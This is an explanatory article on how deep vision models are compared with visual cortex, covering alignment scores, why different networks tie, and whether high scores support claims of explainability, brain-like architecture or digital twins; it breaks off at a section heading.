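# Brain Alignment, Explainability and the Digital-Twin Claim in Deep Vision Models

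## Vision models, visual cortex and three claims about them

A deep vision model is an artificial neural network with many layers that computes visual properties of an image or video and usually outputs a decision, such as "cat" or "chair". Engineers build these models to sort photographs, steer vehicles and read medical scans. Since about 2014, neuroscientists have also used them to predict activity in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes take in. These models predict it better than earlier ones did. Researchers express the quality of a prediction as an alignment score, which measures how closely a model's internal activity matches recorded brain activity. High scores have encouraged three larger claims: that people can understand such a model, that it is built like the brain, and that it can serve as a "digital twin" of a piece of cortex. Judging these claims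 requires some knowledge of the models, the visual system and the instruments that record from it.

### Units, layers and training

The basic part of a network is the unit. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative, so its output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values of the image, the second takes in the outputs of the first, and so on. Without the cut at zero or some other nonlinear step, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and no weighted sum of pixels can pick out a chair from every angle. A unit's feature is the visual property it responds to, such as a tilted edge or a patch of fur.

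A network learns its weights through training, usually starting from random values. The computer runs a labelled picture through the network, compares the output with the label, and works backwards from the error to calculate how a small change in each weight would reduce it, a method called backpropagation. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with more pictures. ImageNet, the dataset used to train most of the early models, holds over a million photographs in a thousand categories. Many newer models learn without labels, by matching pictures to captions or by filling in hidden parts of an image.

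Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) grew out of research on cats. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple" cells, which respond to a bar of a certain tilt at a certain place, and "complex" cells, which respond to the same bar at several nearby places. Kunihiko Fukushima built a working model in 1980 by stacking the two kinds of cell in alternation. A modern CNN does much the same. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how strongly the patch at each position matches. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so a feature still registers when it shifts a little. In 2012 an eight-layer CNN, AlexNet, classified ImageNet images far more accurately than its rivals, and deeper networks followed, including the fifty-layer ResNet-50.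 The resemblance to visual cortex proves little, because engineers deliberately built it in. Lindsay's test for a good model is whether it matches the brain in ways that nobody built in.

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Each layer then combines information across patches through a step called attention. The network calculates a "query", a "key" and a "value" from each patch, compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and updates the patch with the weighted average of the values. A patch containing an ear can therefore use information from a patch containing a tail at the far side of the picture in the first layer, while a CNN's early filters cover only a few neighbouring pixels. Engineers took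 this design from language processing, and no part of it copies a known cell type in visual cortex. A transformer that predicts brain activity well therefore challenges the view that a good match implies a similar structure.

### From the eye to IT, and how to record the journey

Vision starts with light-sensitive cells in the retina. The retina's output travels along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, and from there to the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the head. Signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, IT, on the lower side of the brain. The chain from V1 to IT is called the ventral stream and is the part of the visual system most closely tied to recognising objects. From V1 to IT, the features grow more complex, and each neuron's receptive field, the part of the scene that can affect its firing, gets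 larger. V1 neurons respond to edges. V4 neurons "encode colors and textures and curves and very complicated proto-objects", as the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley puts it in WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*. A simple classifier can identify the object in view from the activity of a population of IT neurons, even when the object's size, position and pose change. The visual cortex also has connections that run backwards between areas and sideways within them, which a standard CNN lacks.

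Most of the single-neuron evidence comes from rhesus macaques. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2023) gives three reasons: macaques recognise objects about as well as people do, their brains are evolutionarily close to ours, and researchers can record from and interfere with their neurons in ways they cannot in humans. The review also defines the task that most of this work addresses, "core object recognition", as recognising objects in images shown in the central ten degrees of the visual field for less than 200 milliseconds, about the length of one glance. We can learn little from this setting about searching a room or following a moving animal.

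Electrodes are thin wires or probes that pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, by which neurons signal. They resolve single milliseconds and often single cells, but they sample only the few hundred neurons near a contact. In calcium imaging, experimenters give neurons, most often in mice, a protein that glows when calcium flows into a firing cell, and film them through a microscope. They can follow thousands of identified neurons at once, but the glow rises and fades far more slowly than a spike, so fine timing is lost. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery, so it suits human volunteers. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by seconds, in small blocks of tissue (voxels) that each contain many thousands of neurons. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) uses typical fMRI data, in which ten people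 watched more than a thousand three-second clips and the data contain one number per voxel for each clip. "The model matches V4" can therefore mean that it predicts the spikes of particular cells in a monkey, or the average blood response of a great many cells in a person.

### How the comparison began

Before 2014 neuroscientists had decent models of V1 but poor ones of V4 and IT. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for networks that were good at recognising objects, rather than fitting a network to neurons, and then checked whether those networks also resembled IT.

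They recorded from electrode arrays in two macaques, with 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The monkeys viewed 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables, pasted at varied sizes and angles onto unrelated backgrounds. Each image was shown for 100 milliseconds, and the team counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. They also generated thousands of small CNNs of one to three layers, which differed in 57 settings such as the number of layers and the type of pooling. The filter weights were drawn at random, and the search for good recognisers changed the settings, including the range the weights came from. Only a simple classifier on top was trained conventionally, so the common description of these networks as "trained" on object recognition is only loosely right.

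The team measured how well each network sorted the objects and how well a weighted sum of its outputs predicted each IT site's response to images left out of the fitting. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among networks selected for recognition. The best recognisers predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting IT, but the latter did not recognise objects as well as the best recognisers. No single setting, such as depth, correlated with IT prediction nearly as strongly as recognition performance did.

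Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network that recognised objects as accurately as a decoder using the IT recordings. Its top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variation (the part of the response that repeats when the same image is shown again) at the typical IT site, almost double the figure for the best earlier model. In V4, the layer below the top accounted for 51.7%, more than the top layer did and well above the best rival model's 34.1%. The order of the layers therefore matched the order of the areas, although the network's features had not been fitted to neurons.

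The team tested whether IT simply encodes object categories, in which case any good recogniser would predict it. They built an ideal observer with perfect access to the category labels. It predicted IT above chance but clearly worse than the network did, and it hardly predicted V4 at all. Labels alone therefore could not account for the network's predictions, which the team attributed to its layered architecture. However, the network left half of the explainable variation unexplained, and every network in the search was a CNN, so the experiment could not show whether a quite different architecture would do as well.

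Other laboratories soon found similar patterns with AlexNet, with human fMRI and with video. By 2018 there were dozens of strong networks but no common measure of how closely they matched the brain. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced one, with a public website where anyone could submit a model. The first version averaged three scores: how well a model predicted 88 V4 neurons, how well it predicted 168 IT neurons, and how closely its pattern of easy and hard images matched that of 1,472 people who did a recognition task online. DenseNet-169, an off-the-shelf CNN, scored highest at 0.549, followed by CORnet-S, a shallow network the group had designed with brain areas in mind, at 0.544 and ResNet-101 at 0.542.

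The top models' scores were very close, and the link Yamins and colleagues had found between recognition accuracy and similarity to the brain weakened among the more accurate models. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated with Brain-Score at 0.92 for networks below 70% accuracy, but there was no significant correlation above that level. PNASNet, the most accurate model in the table at 82.9%, ranked thirteenth on Brain-Score. All the models fell well short of the noise ceiling, which is the best score possible given how much neurons' responses to the same image vary. In IT, the leaders reached about 0.60 against a ceiling of 0.82. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) found a similar trend across more than 600 models in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. Larger models kept getting closer to human behaviour, while their match with neurons levelled off.

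### Three claims and one V4 neuron

When a model ranks high for resemblance to the brain, people may infer that it is like the brain in other ways too. Three such inferences need to be distinguished.

The explainability claim is that if a model matches the brain, people can understand what it computes and why. The claim is appealing because what physiologists know about V4 seems to apply to a model layer labelled "V4". Brain-Score's builders do not rely on it. Schrimpf (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, declines to require that models be "simple and immediately explainable", and Kar and DiCarlo leave explainability off their list of requirements because the field does not agree on it.

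The architecture claim is that a model that matches the brain is built like the visual system. The Brain-Score group did commit itself to this claim in its 2018 preprint, which starts from the premise that the networks most similar to the brain in function "will contain mechanisms that are most like those used by the brain". The score could not test this because it included no measure of anatomy, though the group planned to add one. A model can also be built like the brain in some respects and not others. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, point out that a modeller may attribute a network's hierarchy to the brain without attributing its one-way wiring or its learning rule. Even the hierarchy may be unnecessary. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*,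 fitted networks directly to human fMRI data from V1 to V4 and got features that did not follow the order of the areas.

The twin claim is that a model that matches a brain region is a digital twin of it, a stand-in on which researchers can run experiments they cannot run on the animal or person. It is the newest and best funded of the three claims. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, presents a model trained on human fMRI as a "digital visual brain" that simulates how perturbing one region affects others. Stanford University plans to build a twin of the whole human brain from data that scientists will collect over five years, according to *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) puts investment in models of this general kind at tens of millions of dollars.

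An example with one neuron is enough to distinguish the claims. Suppose a V4 cell in a macaque fires when a dot appears in its receptive field, and three networks predict its responses to a test set of photographs equally well. The networks have identical alignment scores, so the scores don't reflect any differences between them.

The first imaginary network is tiny, and a person can follow its few steps, so it is explainable. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) made real networks of this kind in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*. They shrank a V4 model of 60 million parameters about 5,000-fold with little loss of accuracy, and could then work out how one model neuron detects dots. But the imaginary network has only a handful of filters and nothing corresponding to V2 or to feedback, so it is not built like the visual system. Its predictions also go wrong when the experimenters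 swap photographs for moving scenes, so it is not a usable substitute for the cell.

The second network is a large one, a ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) kept its weights fixed and fitted a separate readout for each V4 neuron, a set of weights that predicts the neuron's response from the network's features. For 205 of 394 neurons, the predictions passed their accuracy threshold, a correlation of 0.4 with the neuron's average response. They called these models functional digital twins and ran 1.2 million images through them, far more than any monkey could view. If the imagined version correctly predicted the dot cell's response to every stimulus anyone tried, including moving scenes, it would be a twin in the sense that matters to an experimenter.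 But its millions of weights still wouldn't explain why dots drive the cell, and engineers chose its wiring to classify photographs, without reference to a monkey's anatomy.

For the third, suppose that a team wires a network from anatomical measurements, with areas in the right order and proportions and with lateral and feedback connections between the right populations. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues describe a modest step in this direction, CORnet-S, which has four areas and recurrent connections. The imagined network would be built like the visual system. It could easily be harder to understand than the ResNet, because activity circulates through it and no unit's response depends on one layer alone. It could also match the anatomy of macaques in general but miss the peculiarities of this cell in this monkey,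 so that its predictions diverge from the recordings for images outside the test photographs.

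## What an alignment score measures, and why different models tie

Networks that differ in size, wiring and behaviour on new stimuli can have the same alignment score because of how researchers calculate it. Most researchers use one of two methods. Linear predictivity fits weights that predict each neuron's response from the model's features, then tests the predictions on new images. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares which images produce similar responses in the model and in the brain, without fitting any weights.

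### Predicting a neuron with a weighted sum

Linear predictivity starts from two tables about the same images. The first, X, has a row for each image and a column for each feature in one layer of the model. The second has a row for each image and a column for each neuron or fMRI voxel. Taking one neuron's column of responses, y, the researcher looks for a list of weights β, the readout, that brings Xβ close to y. A layer can have hundreds of thousands of features and an experiment only a few thousand images, so plain least squares could match every response by exploiting accidents in the data. Ridge regression limits this by putting a price on large weights:

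β̂ = argmin ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖², which has the solution β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

A larger λ means smaller weights, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. The researcher picks λ by trying several values on part of the fitting data, then uses the fitted weights to predict responses to images left out of the fitting. The score is either the correlation r between predicted and recorded responses, or R², which is one minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared deviations of the responses from their average. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) follow the usual procedure. They hold out a fifth of the images at a time and take the median correlation across units. They repeat this for every layer of the model and report the best layer, which gives a deep network many chances to score well.

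Take a layer with just two features, and a neuron whose responses are spikes above or below its average. The researcher fits on four images with the features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), to which the neuron responded with 7, 1, −1 and −7. Least squares gives the weights 4 and 3, which reproduce all four responses exactly. With λ = 4 the weights shrink to 2 and 1.5. Four held-out images then give this result:

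| Held-out image | Features | Recorded | Predicted, λ = 0 | Predicted, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | (2, 0) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Lamp | (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Boat | (−2, 0) | 0 | −8 | −4 |
| Pear | (0, −2) | −8 | −6 | −3 |

The fit was perfect on the first four images, but on the new ones the predictions correlate with the recordings at only 0.70, with or without the penalty. R² is 0.19 without the penalty and 0.48 with it, because R² depends on the overall size of the predictions and the correlation does not. Two papers can therefore report quite different figures for the same model and neurons.

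Part of the gap between 0.70 and 1 arises because the neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. Experimenters estimate this variability by repeating the images, splitting the repeats into two halves, averaging each half and correlating the two averages across images. If the halves correlate at h, the average over all repeats has a reliability of 2h / (1 + h). The square root of that reliability is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected between any model and that average. If the halves correlate at 0.47, the reliability is 0.64 and the noise ceiling is 0.80. The corrected correlation is therefore 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.88, and the model explains 0.70² / 0.64, or 77%, of the explainable variance.

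### Comparing distances between images

For RSA, the researcher measures how differently the model responds to each pair of images, commonly as one minus the correlation between the two lists of unit activities. These values form a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. The researcher builds a second matrix from the brain area's responses to the same images, and the score is the correlation between the two matrices. The rows and columns of both matrices stand for images, so the researcher doesn't need to match units with neurons.

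For the four held-out images above, the straight-line distance in the model's feature space is 4 between the fox and the boat, 4 between the lamp and the pear, and 2.83 for each of the other four pairs. If the distances between a brain area's responses to these images have the same proportions, the RSA score is 1, regardless of how the individual neurons respond.

Han and colleagues use a closely related measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y are the tables of model and brain responses, with each column's mean subtracted, linear CKA equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Under certain conditions, it is equivalent to a version of RSA.

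### Different codes with the same score

Suppose a second model has features that are mixtures of the first model's, so that its table is XA, where A is a square matrix with an inverse. If the weights β suit the first model, the weights A⁻¹β suit the second, because

(XA)(A⁻¹β) = Xβ.

The same holds for new images. Every prediction that one model can produce, the other can produce too, so least squares arrives at the same best prediction for both, and they get the same score for every neuron in the brain. (This requires more fitting images than features, and no redundant features. Otherwise many sets of weights fit equally well and the outcome depends on which one the software returns.)

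A can greatly change how a layer represents features without affecting the score. One layer might have one unit for fur and another for tilt, while every unit in the second layer responds to a blend of the two. A can also reduce a feature to a thousandth of its strength, so that it hardly influences anything the network does, and least squares will give it a weight a thousand times larger.

The ridge penalty removes some of this freedom. If A stretches or squashes the features, the weights needed to undo it may become too expensive. If A only rotates the feature space, so that AᵀA = I, the new weights Aᵀβ have the same total size as the old ones, the penalty is the same, and so is the score. RSA with straight-line distances has the same blind spot, since a rotation leaves all the distances alone. The example shows the difference:

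| Change to the model's features | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 4 | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Second feature at a tenth of its strength | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

In the last row, least squares raises the second weight from 3 to 30 and nothing else changes. Ridge regression keeps that weight small, so the second feature contributes almost nothing to the predictions. RSA changes most, because the distance between the lamp and the pear falls from 4 to 0.4. RSA is the stricter measure here, but neither it nor ridge regression can distinguish a layer with one unit per property from one in which every unit responds a little to every property. That difference matters for explaining what a particular unit does.

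Regression also does little to penalize a model for having features that the neurons lack. If a model contains the features needed to predict the neurons' responses and thousands more that no neuron shares, the fit can give the extra features weights close to zero.

Any score covers only the images in the test set. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues looked for mismatches on other images by generating model metamers, synthetic images that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a given natural image. People often could not recognise the metamers generated from the late layers of leading networks. A model's score on the usual brain benchmarks did not predict how recognisable its metamers were.

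### Nine networks, two brain areas

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine CNNs with fMRI recordings from 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million parameters. The score was RSA with a fitting step. The team extracted the hundred dimensions of each layer that varied most across 3,020 natural photographs, then weighted those dimensions, and then the layers, to match the human matrices. They tested the result on images and people left out of the fitting.

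They also made an untrained copy of each network by replacing its weights with random numbers of the same mean and spread. Before the dimensions were weighted, the untrained copies accounted for 12% of the explainable variance in human IT. Training on ImageNet alone raised this to 19%, weighting alone raised it to 21%, and the two together raised it to 48%. The networks had evidently learned useful features, but in the wrong proportions, and much of the final match came from the researchers' weighting.

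Before that adjustment, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than the ordinary variation between human participants, and afterwards none did. Neither a network's depth nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how well it matched IT.

The same nine networks could also be weighted to match V1, and they tied again, although V1 and IT arrange the images quite differently. One person's V1 matrix correlated at 0.38 with the group's V1 matrix but at only 0.16 with the group's IT matrix. If weighting can make any of the nine networks match either of two dissimilar areas, we learn little about a particular network from a good match with one area.

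With RSA on human data, researchers usually estimate the noise ceiling from differences between people. Storrs and colleagues correlated each test participant's matrix with the average over all participants for an upper bound, and with the average over only the fitting participants for a lower bound. The squared ceiling was about 0.16, so even an ideal model would have left most of the raw variation in one person's matrix unexplained. The 48% is a raw value of 0.08 divided by that ceiling. Three of the nine networks did not differ significantly from the lower bound, so 62 images and 24 people were not enough to separate them from an ideal model, though a larger dataset might be.

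Storrs and colleagues concluded that the networks' shared design, a deep feedforward stack of filters that each cover a small region, matters more than their differences. That explanation is probably too narrow, because vision transformers, which can combine distant patches in their first layer, also tie with CNNs. Han and colleagues compared 15 networks of both kinds on Brain-Score's macaque data, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.02 in each of V2, V4 and IT. V1 was the exception, and the three best networks there had front ends designed to copy known properties of V1. Höfling and colleagues cite a similar result from Colin Conwell and colleagues, who found in 2024 that very different architectures reach similar alignment with the human brain. The variety of images in a model's training set, its "visual diet", had the most consistent effect on alignment.

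### A known network in the brain's place

Ties could mean that the networks are equally good or equally poor models of visual cortex, or that the scores are too insensitive to distinguish them. Nobody can settle this with real recordings, because the correct model of the brain is unknown. Han and colleagues therefore used a known network in place of the brain.

The study used six networks with different designs: AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information across patches without convolution or attention. One network stood in for the brain. The study recorded 3,000 units in one of its layers while it processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects, then scored all six networks as candidate models. The candidates therefore included a network with the correct architecture, usually trained from a different random start. The recordings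 had no noise and covered far more units than the few hundred neurons in a typical experiment, so a sound method should have identified the correct architecture easily.

With linear regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The most troubling error was confusing ResNet18, which is purely feedforward, with CORnet-S, which is recurrent. A scientist who trusted the ranking would have concluded that the unknown system had recurrent connections when it had none. CKA ranked the correct architecture first every time, though some wrong candidates came close. Comparing all the units of a layer instead of a sample gave the correct candidates a wide lead.

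The choice of images also mattered. To measure how far the correct candidate stood out, the researchers used an identifiability index, (m − w) / (m + w), where m is the score of the matching architecture and w is the average score of the others. The index was higher for synthetic objects and natural photographs than for textures and noise, which Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. Textures and noise did worse even for the early layers that supposedly correspond to those areas. This may be partly because there were only 135 of these images, against about 3,000 in each of the other sets.

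The team also tested whether scores could reveal just the general type of a network. They compared 12 CNNs and 14 transformers with three targets, leaving the exact target architecture out of the candidates because it would surely be missing in neuroscience too. For a third of the layers in a ResNet34, regression scores did not differ significantly between the two types. AlexNet's regression scores against the macaque brain were also as high as its scores against another AlexNet, or slightly higher, so a more brain-like model may have little room to score higher.

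The same problem arises outside vision networks. Tatiana Engel, a computational neuroscientist then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, encountered it while studying how neurons reach decisions. She and Mikhail Genkin fitted flexible models to synthetic data whose dynamics they had chosen. The models that predicted best were sometimes the furthest from the true system and had features it lacked. "A model can make good predictions about data and still be wrong," Engel said in Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022). Their study, *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020), also proposes a remedy. Features of the real system, unlike those due to noise, should reappear when the model is fitted to a different sample of data. Selecting models by this agreement recovered the correct dynamics from the synthetic data. They then applied the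 method to spikes from monkey visual cortex, where the result can't be checked against known dynamics.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues stated the general conclusion in the title of their 2024 position paper, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*.

### What the models have in common

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer a reason for the ties that doesn't depend on faults in the scores. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and measured how far each dimension recurred across networks. The dimensions that best matched human fMRI responses were those that nearly all the networks had learned. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

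This agrees with a result from Storrs and colleagues, who varied the number of dimensions in one of their networks and found that its match with IT stopped improving at around fifty. If a few shared dimensions account for most of the score, networks will tie even if they differ greatly in everything else. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* offers similar evidence from scene perception, where vision models matched a cortical region better the more similar that region's responses were across people.

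The ties are partly a finding about vision, since systems that learn from natural images seem to arrive at some of the same broad distinctions. But this resemblance is modest and helps little in choosing between networks.

### Scores tie, patterns across the cortex don't

Höfling and colleagues looked at many brain regions at once to extract more information from the data. They scored 47 pretrained models against fMRI recordings of ten people watching short video clips, using both RSA and ridge regression in 19 visual regions. They fitted on 1,000 clips, which each person had seen three times, and tested on 102 clips, which each had seen ten times. The models included 26 versions of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks with indoor scenes, as well as object recognisers, networks trained to match pictures with captions (CLIP), video models and VGGT, a transformer trained to infer three-dimensional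 structure.

V-JEPA 2, a family of transformers that learn from video by predicting hidden parts of it, had the highest overall scores on both measures, with CLIP and VGGT close behind. To define a tie, the team resampled the ten participants many times and calculated a 95% interval for the top model's average score. Any model whose average fell inside that interval counted as "effectively equivalent", and most regions had several such models. The interval is fairly wide with only ten people, which makes ties more likely, but the tied models still differed in training data, objective and architecture.

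The team then compared these scores with how well one person's brain predicts another's. On ridge regression, the best models equalled or beat the human brains in almost every region, but the variance explained was low. In V1, V-JEPA 2 models explained roughly 13 to 17% of the variance in a person's responses, about as much as another person's V1 could explain. A single brain is also at a disadvantage as a predictor, because its recordings contain noise and a model's features do not. When the researchers averaged the other nine people into one reference brain, the score the models had to match rose substantially. On RSA, the models did not match the human brains in this way. In V1, the strongest V-JEPA 2 model reached 57% of the score that one brain achieves with another.

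The new step was what they call alignment pattern analysis. Take one person's V1 and score how well it matches another person's V1, V2, V3 and so on through all 19 regions. The resulting list of 19 numbers is V1's alignment pattern. The same can be done with a model layer, giving

α = [M(φ, ψ₁), M(φ, ψ₂), …, M(φ, ψ₁₉)],

where φ is the layer, ψ₁ to ψ₁₉ are the regions and M is the alignment measure. The similarity between a model's pattern and the human one is the correlation between the two lists. The intuition is that features become more complex from V1 upwards, so a good model of V1 should match V1 well and higher areas less well. A layer that matches all of them equally is probably useful for prediction but a poor candidate for V1.

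The human patterns were stable from person to person and distinct for each region. As a check, the team compared them with the density of nerve-fibre tracts between regions, estimated from diffusion scans of 1,065 other people. The patterns matched tract density better than chance in six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, but the link was not significant in the others.

None of the models reproduced the patterns as well as one human brain reproduced another's. The model with the highest ordinary score often did not reproduce the patterns best, and the V-JEPA 2 models, which won overall, reproduced them poorly in most regions. Requiring a model to tie with the best on both criteria greatly reduced the number of candidates and removed V-JEPA 2 almost everywhere.

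This is good evidence that ordinary scores hide real differences, but weaker evidence about mechanism. fMRI blurs the signals of neighbouring areas in every participant, which may add features to the human patterns that no model of neurons would show. Höfling and colleagues claim only that matching the pattern is a stricter requirement, one that separates a tool for predicting responses from a model of the computation.

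### Which parts of the response a model recovers

A second study from 2026 examines what lies behind a single score within one region. The activity of a region with a thousand voxels can vary in a thousand independent ways, or dimensions, each a pattern of voxels rising and falling together. Two models could predict responses equally well on average while capturing different dimensions. Abdulkadir Canatar and colleagues had developed a theory of this in 2023, showing that equal prediction scores can arise from differently structured features that line up with the brain's responses in different ways.

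In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used recordings from eight people who had seen the same 515 natural images at least three times each. To find which dimensions were worth predicting in each region from V1 to V4, they split the repeats of each image into two halves, predicted one half from the other, and kept the dimensions that the prediction recovered. They repeated this with many random splits, ranked the dimensions by how consistently they were recovered, and gave each a weight ω accordingly. On average, three dimensions carried 89% of the total weight.

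They next predicted the region's responses from a model, or from another person's brain, and measured how much of each ranked dimension was present in the predictions. Call this share c, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present. The coverage of the first k dimensions is the weighted average

(ω₁c₁ + … + ωₖcₖ) / (ω₁ + … + ωₖ).

If the first dimension has weight 0.8 and is fully present, and the second has weight 0.2 and is half present, coverage is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. When the source was another person's brain, coverage averaged 0.96 for the first dimension and 0.87 for the first ten.

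The models were ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, each in a version trained on ImageNet and a version with random weights. In 29 cases, the trained and random versions of the same architecture had prediction accuracies within 0.01 of each other, with an average difference of 0.002. Coverage of the first ten dimensions, however, was on average 0.149 higher in the trained versions. For comparison, the researchers looked at pairs of human brains with similarly close accuracy and found that 90% of them differed in coverage by less than 0.035. Of the 29 model pairs, 23 differed by more than that, and in 21 of those the trained network had the higher coverage.

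An untrained network can therefore match a trained one on prediction accuracy in these early and intermediate areas but still miss reproducible parts of the response. The gap between trained and random networks remained when Nakamura and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions at two or three, so it doesn't arise only because predictions with more dimensions cover more of the response. They can't yet say what the missing dimensions represent, because similar solutions can rotate into one another. Their data also stop at V4, so the analysis has yet to be done in the object-selective areas of IT, where ties have attracted the most attention.

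### Does better AI still mean a better match?

The link between recognition accuracy and neural prediction looked encouraging in 2014 but was already weakening by 2018. Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre titled their sceptical 2025 article *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. Höfling and colleagues read it as arguing that recent systems improve their performance by finding solutions that may differ from the brain's.

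Höfling and colleagues' tables offer some support for this. They include four sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, all trained to recognise objects on the same ImageNet photographs. In LO2, a region of the lateral occipital cortex, RSA scores relative to the human benchmark fell steadily as the network grew, from 0.29 for the smallest through 0.22 and 0.20 to 0.12 for the largest. In V1 they rose with size, from 0.19 to 0.31. Ridge regression scores in LO2 barely changed, with R² between 0.26 and 0.28 for all four. Depending on the region and the metric, these results could be used to argue that scale helps, hurts or makes no difference.

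Larger surveys support the case for scale. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf compared over 600 models with eight neural datasets, including electrode recordings and fMRI. Alignment improved with the amount of computation and data used in pretraining. They call this trend "pretraining saturation", which suggests diminishing gains. Gokce and Schrimpf had also found in an earlier survey that the match with neurons levelled off.

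The two positions may be less opposed than they look. More computation and more varied images can bring a model closer to the brain, as Conwell's result about visual diet suggests, while higher accuracy on a recognition test does not. But a higher alignment score may not mean a closer match. V-JEPA 2, which was trained at large scale, topped the fMRI comparison, yet its pattern across regions was wrong. Linear predictivity could rise because the regression has richer features to draw on, without the model computing them in a more brain-like way. The case for scaling would be more persuasive if scaling also improved the alignment patterns or the coverage of reproducible dimensions.

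### Proposed repairs

The simplest proposal is to change what counts as success. In 2025 Jenelle Feather, Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues suggested the NeuroAI Turing Test, which a model passes if its internal activity is as close to a brain's as one brain's is to another's, on the same measure. This gives the score a natural unit, and models no longer have to predict quirks unique to one individual. But Höfling and colleagues found that the best models already pass when the measure is ridge regression. With a flexible measure and noisy recordings, passing is too easy. Alignment patterns and Nakamura and colleagues' coverage both make the comparison with other brains more demanding.

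Researchers usually decide by habit how freely to reweight a model's features. Another group, led by Imran Thobani and including Daniel Yamins, proposes basing that decision on what they call inter-animal transforms, the mappings needed to turn one animal's responses into another's. If a restricted mapping works between animals, there is no reason to give models a looser one, but it is unfair to hold models to a mapping so strict that even animals of the same species fail under it. For the example with two features, this would mean checking whether two monkeys' V4 responses ever differ by a tenfold squashing of one feature. If they never do, a measure that allows for it is too lenient.

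Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar (2026) also predict model units from neurons. According to Nakamura and colleagues' summary, they find that features that help a model predict the brain are not always recoverable from the brain's activity. The reverse prediction detects surplus features that an ordinary regression misses.

Han and colleagues would rather test models on critical stimuli, which are images for which rival models make different predictions. Most test sets contain whatever photographs were available, and rival models make similar predictions for them. For instance, an experimenter could alter one part of an image and see whether a neuron's response to a distant part changes. A network with small local filters predicts no such interaction in its early layers, while a densely connected one allows it, so one such experiment might separate two designs that score about the same on thousands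 of ordinary photographs. They also think that confirming a model's architecture may need separate anatomical and physiological work, with little guidance from the scores.

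## Whether predicting the visual cortex explains it

Neuroscientists who model vision usually want to know how the visual system recognises things, and an alignment score doesn't tell them that by itself. Many of them think that deep networks supply an explanation all the same. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Prediction: the model predicts how neurons respond to images that played no part in the fitting.
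2. Mapping: the model's layers correspond to areas of the ventral stream.
3. Access: researchers can inspect and alter every unit in the model.
4. Conclusion: the model explains how the ventral stream recognises objects.

All three premises are partly true. Whether they support the conclusion depends on how far each one reaches and on what an explanation is.

### How far the premises hold

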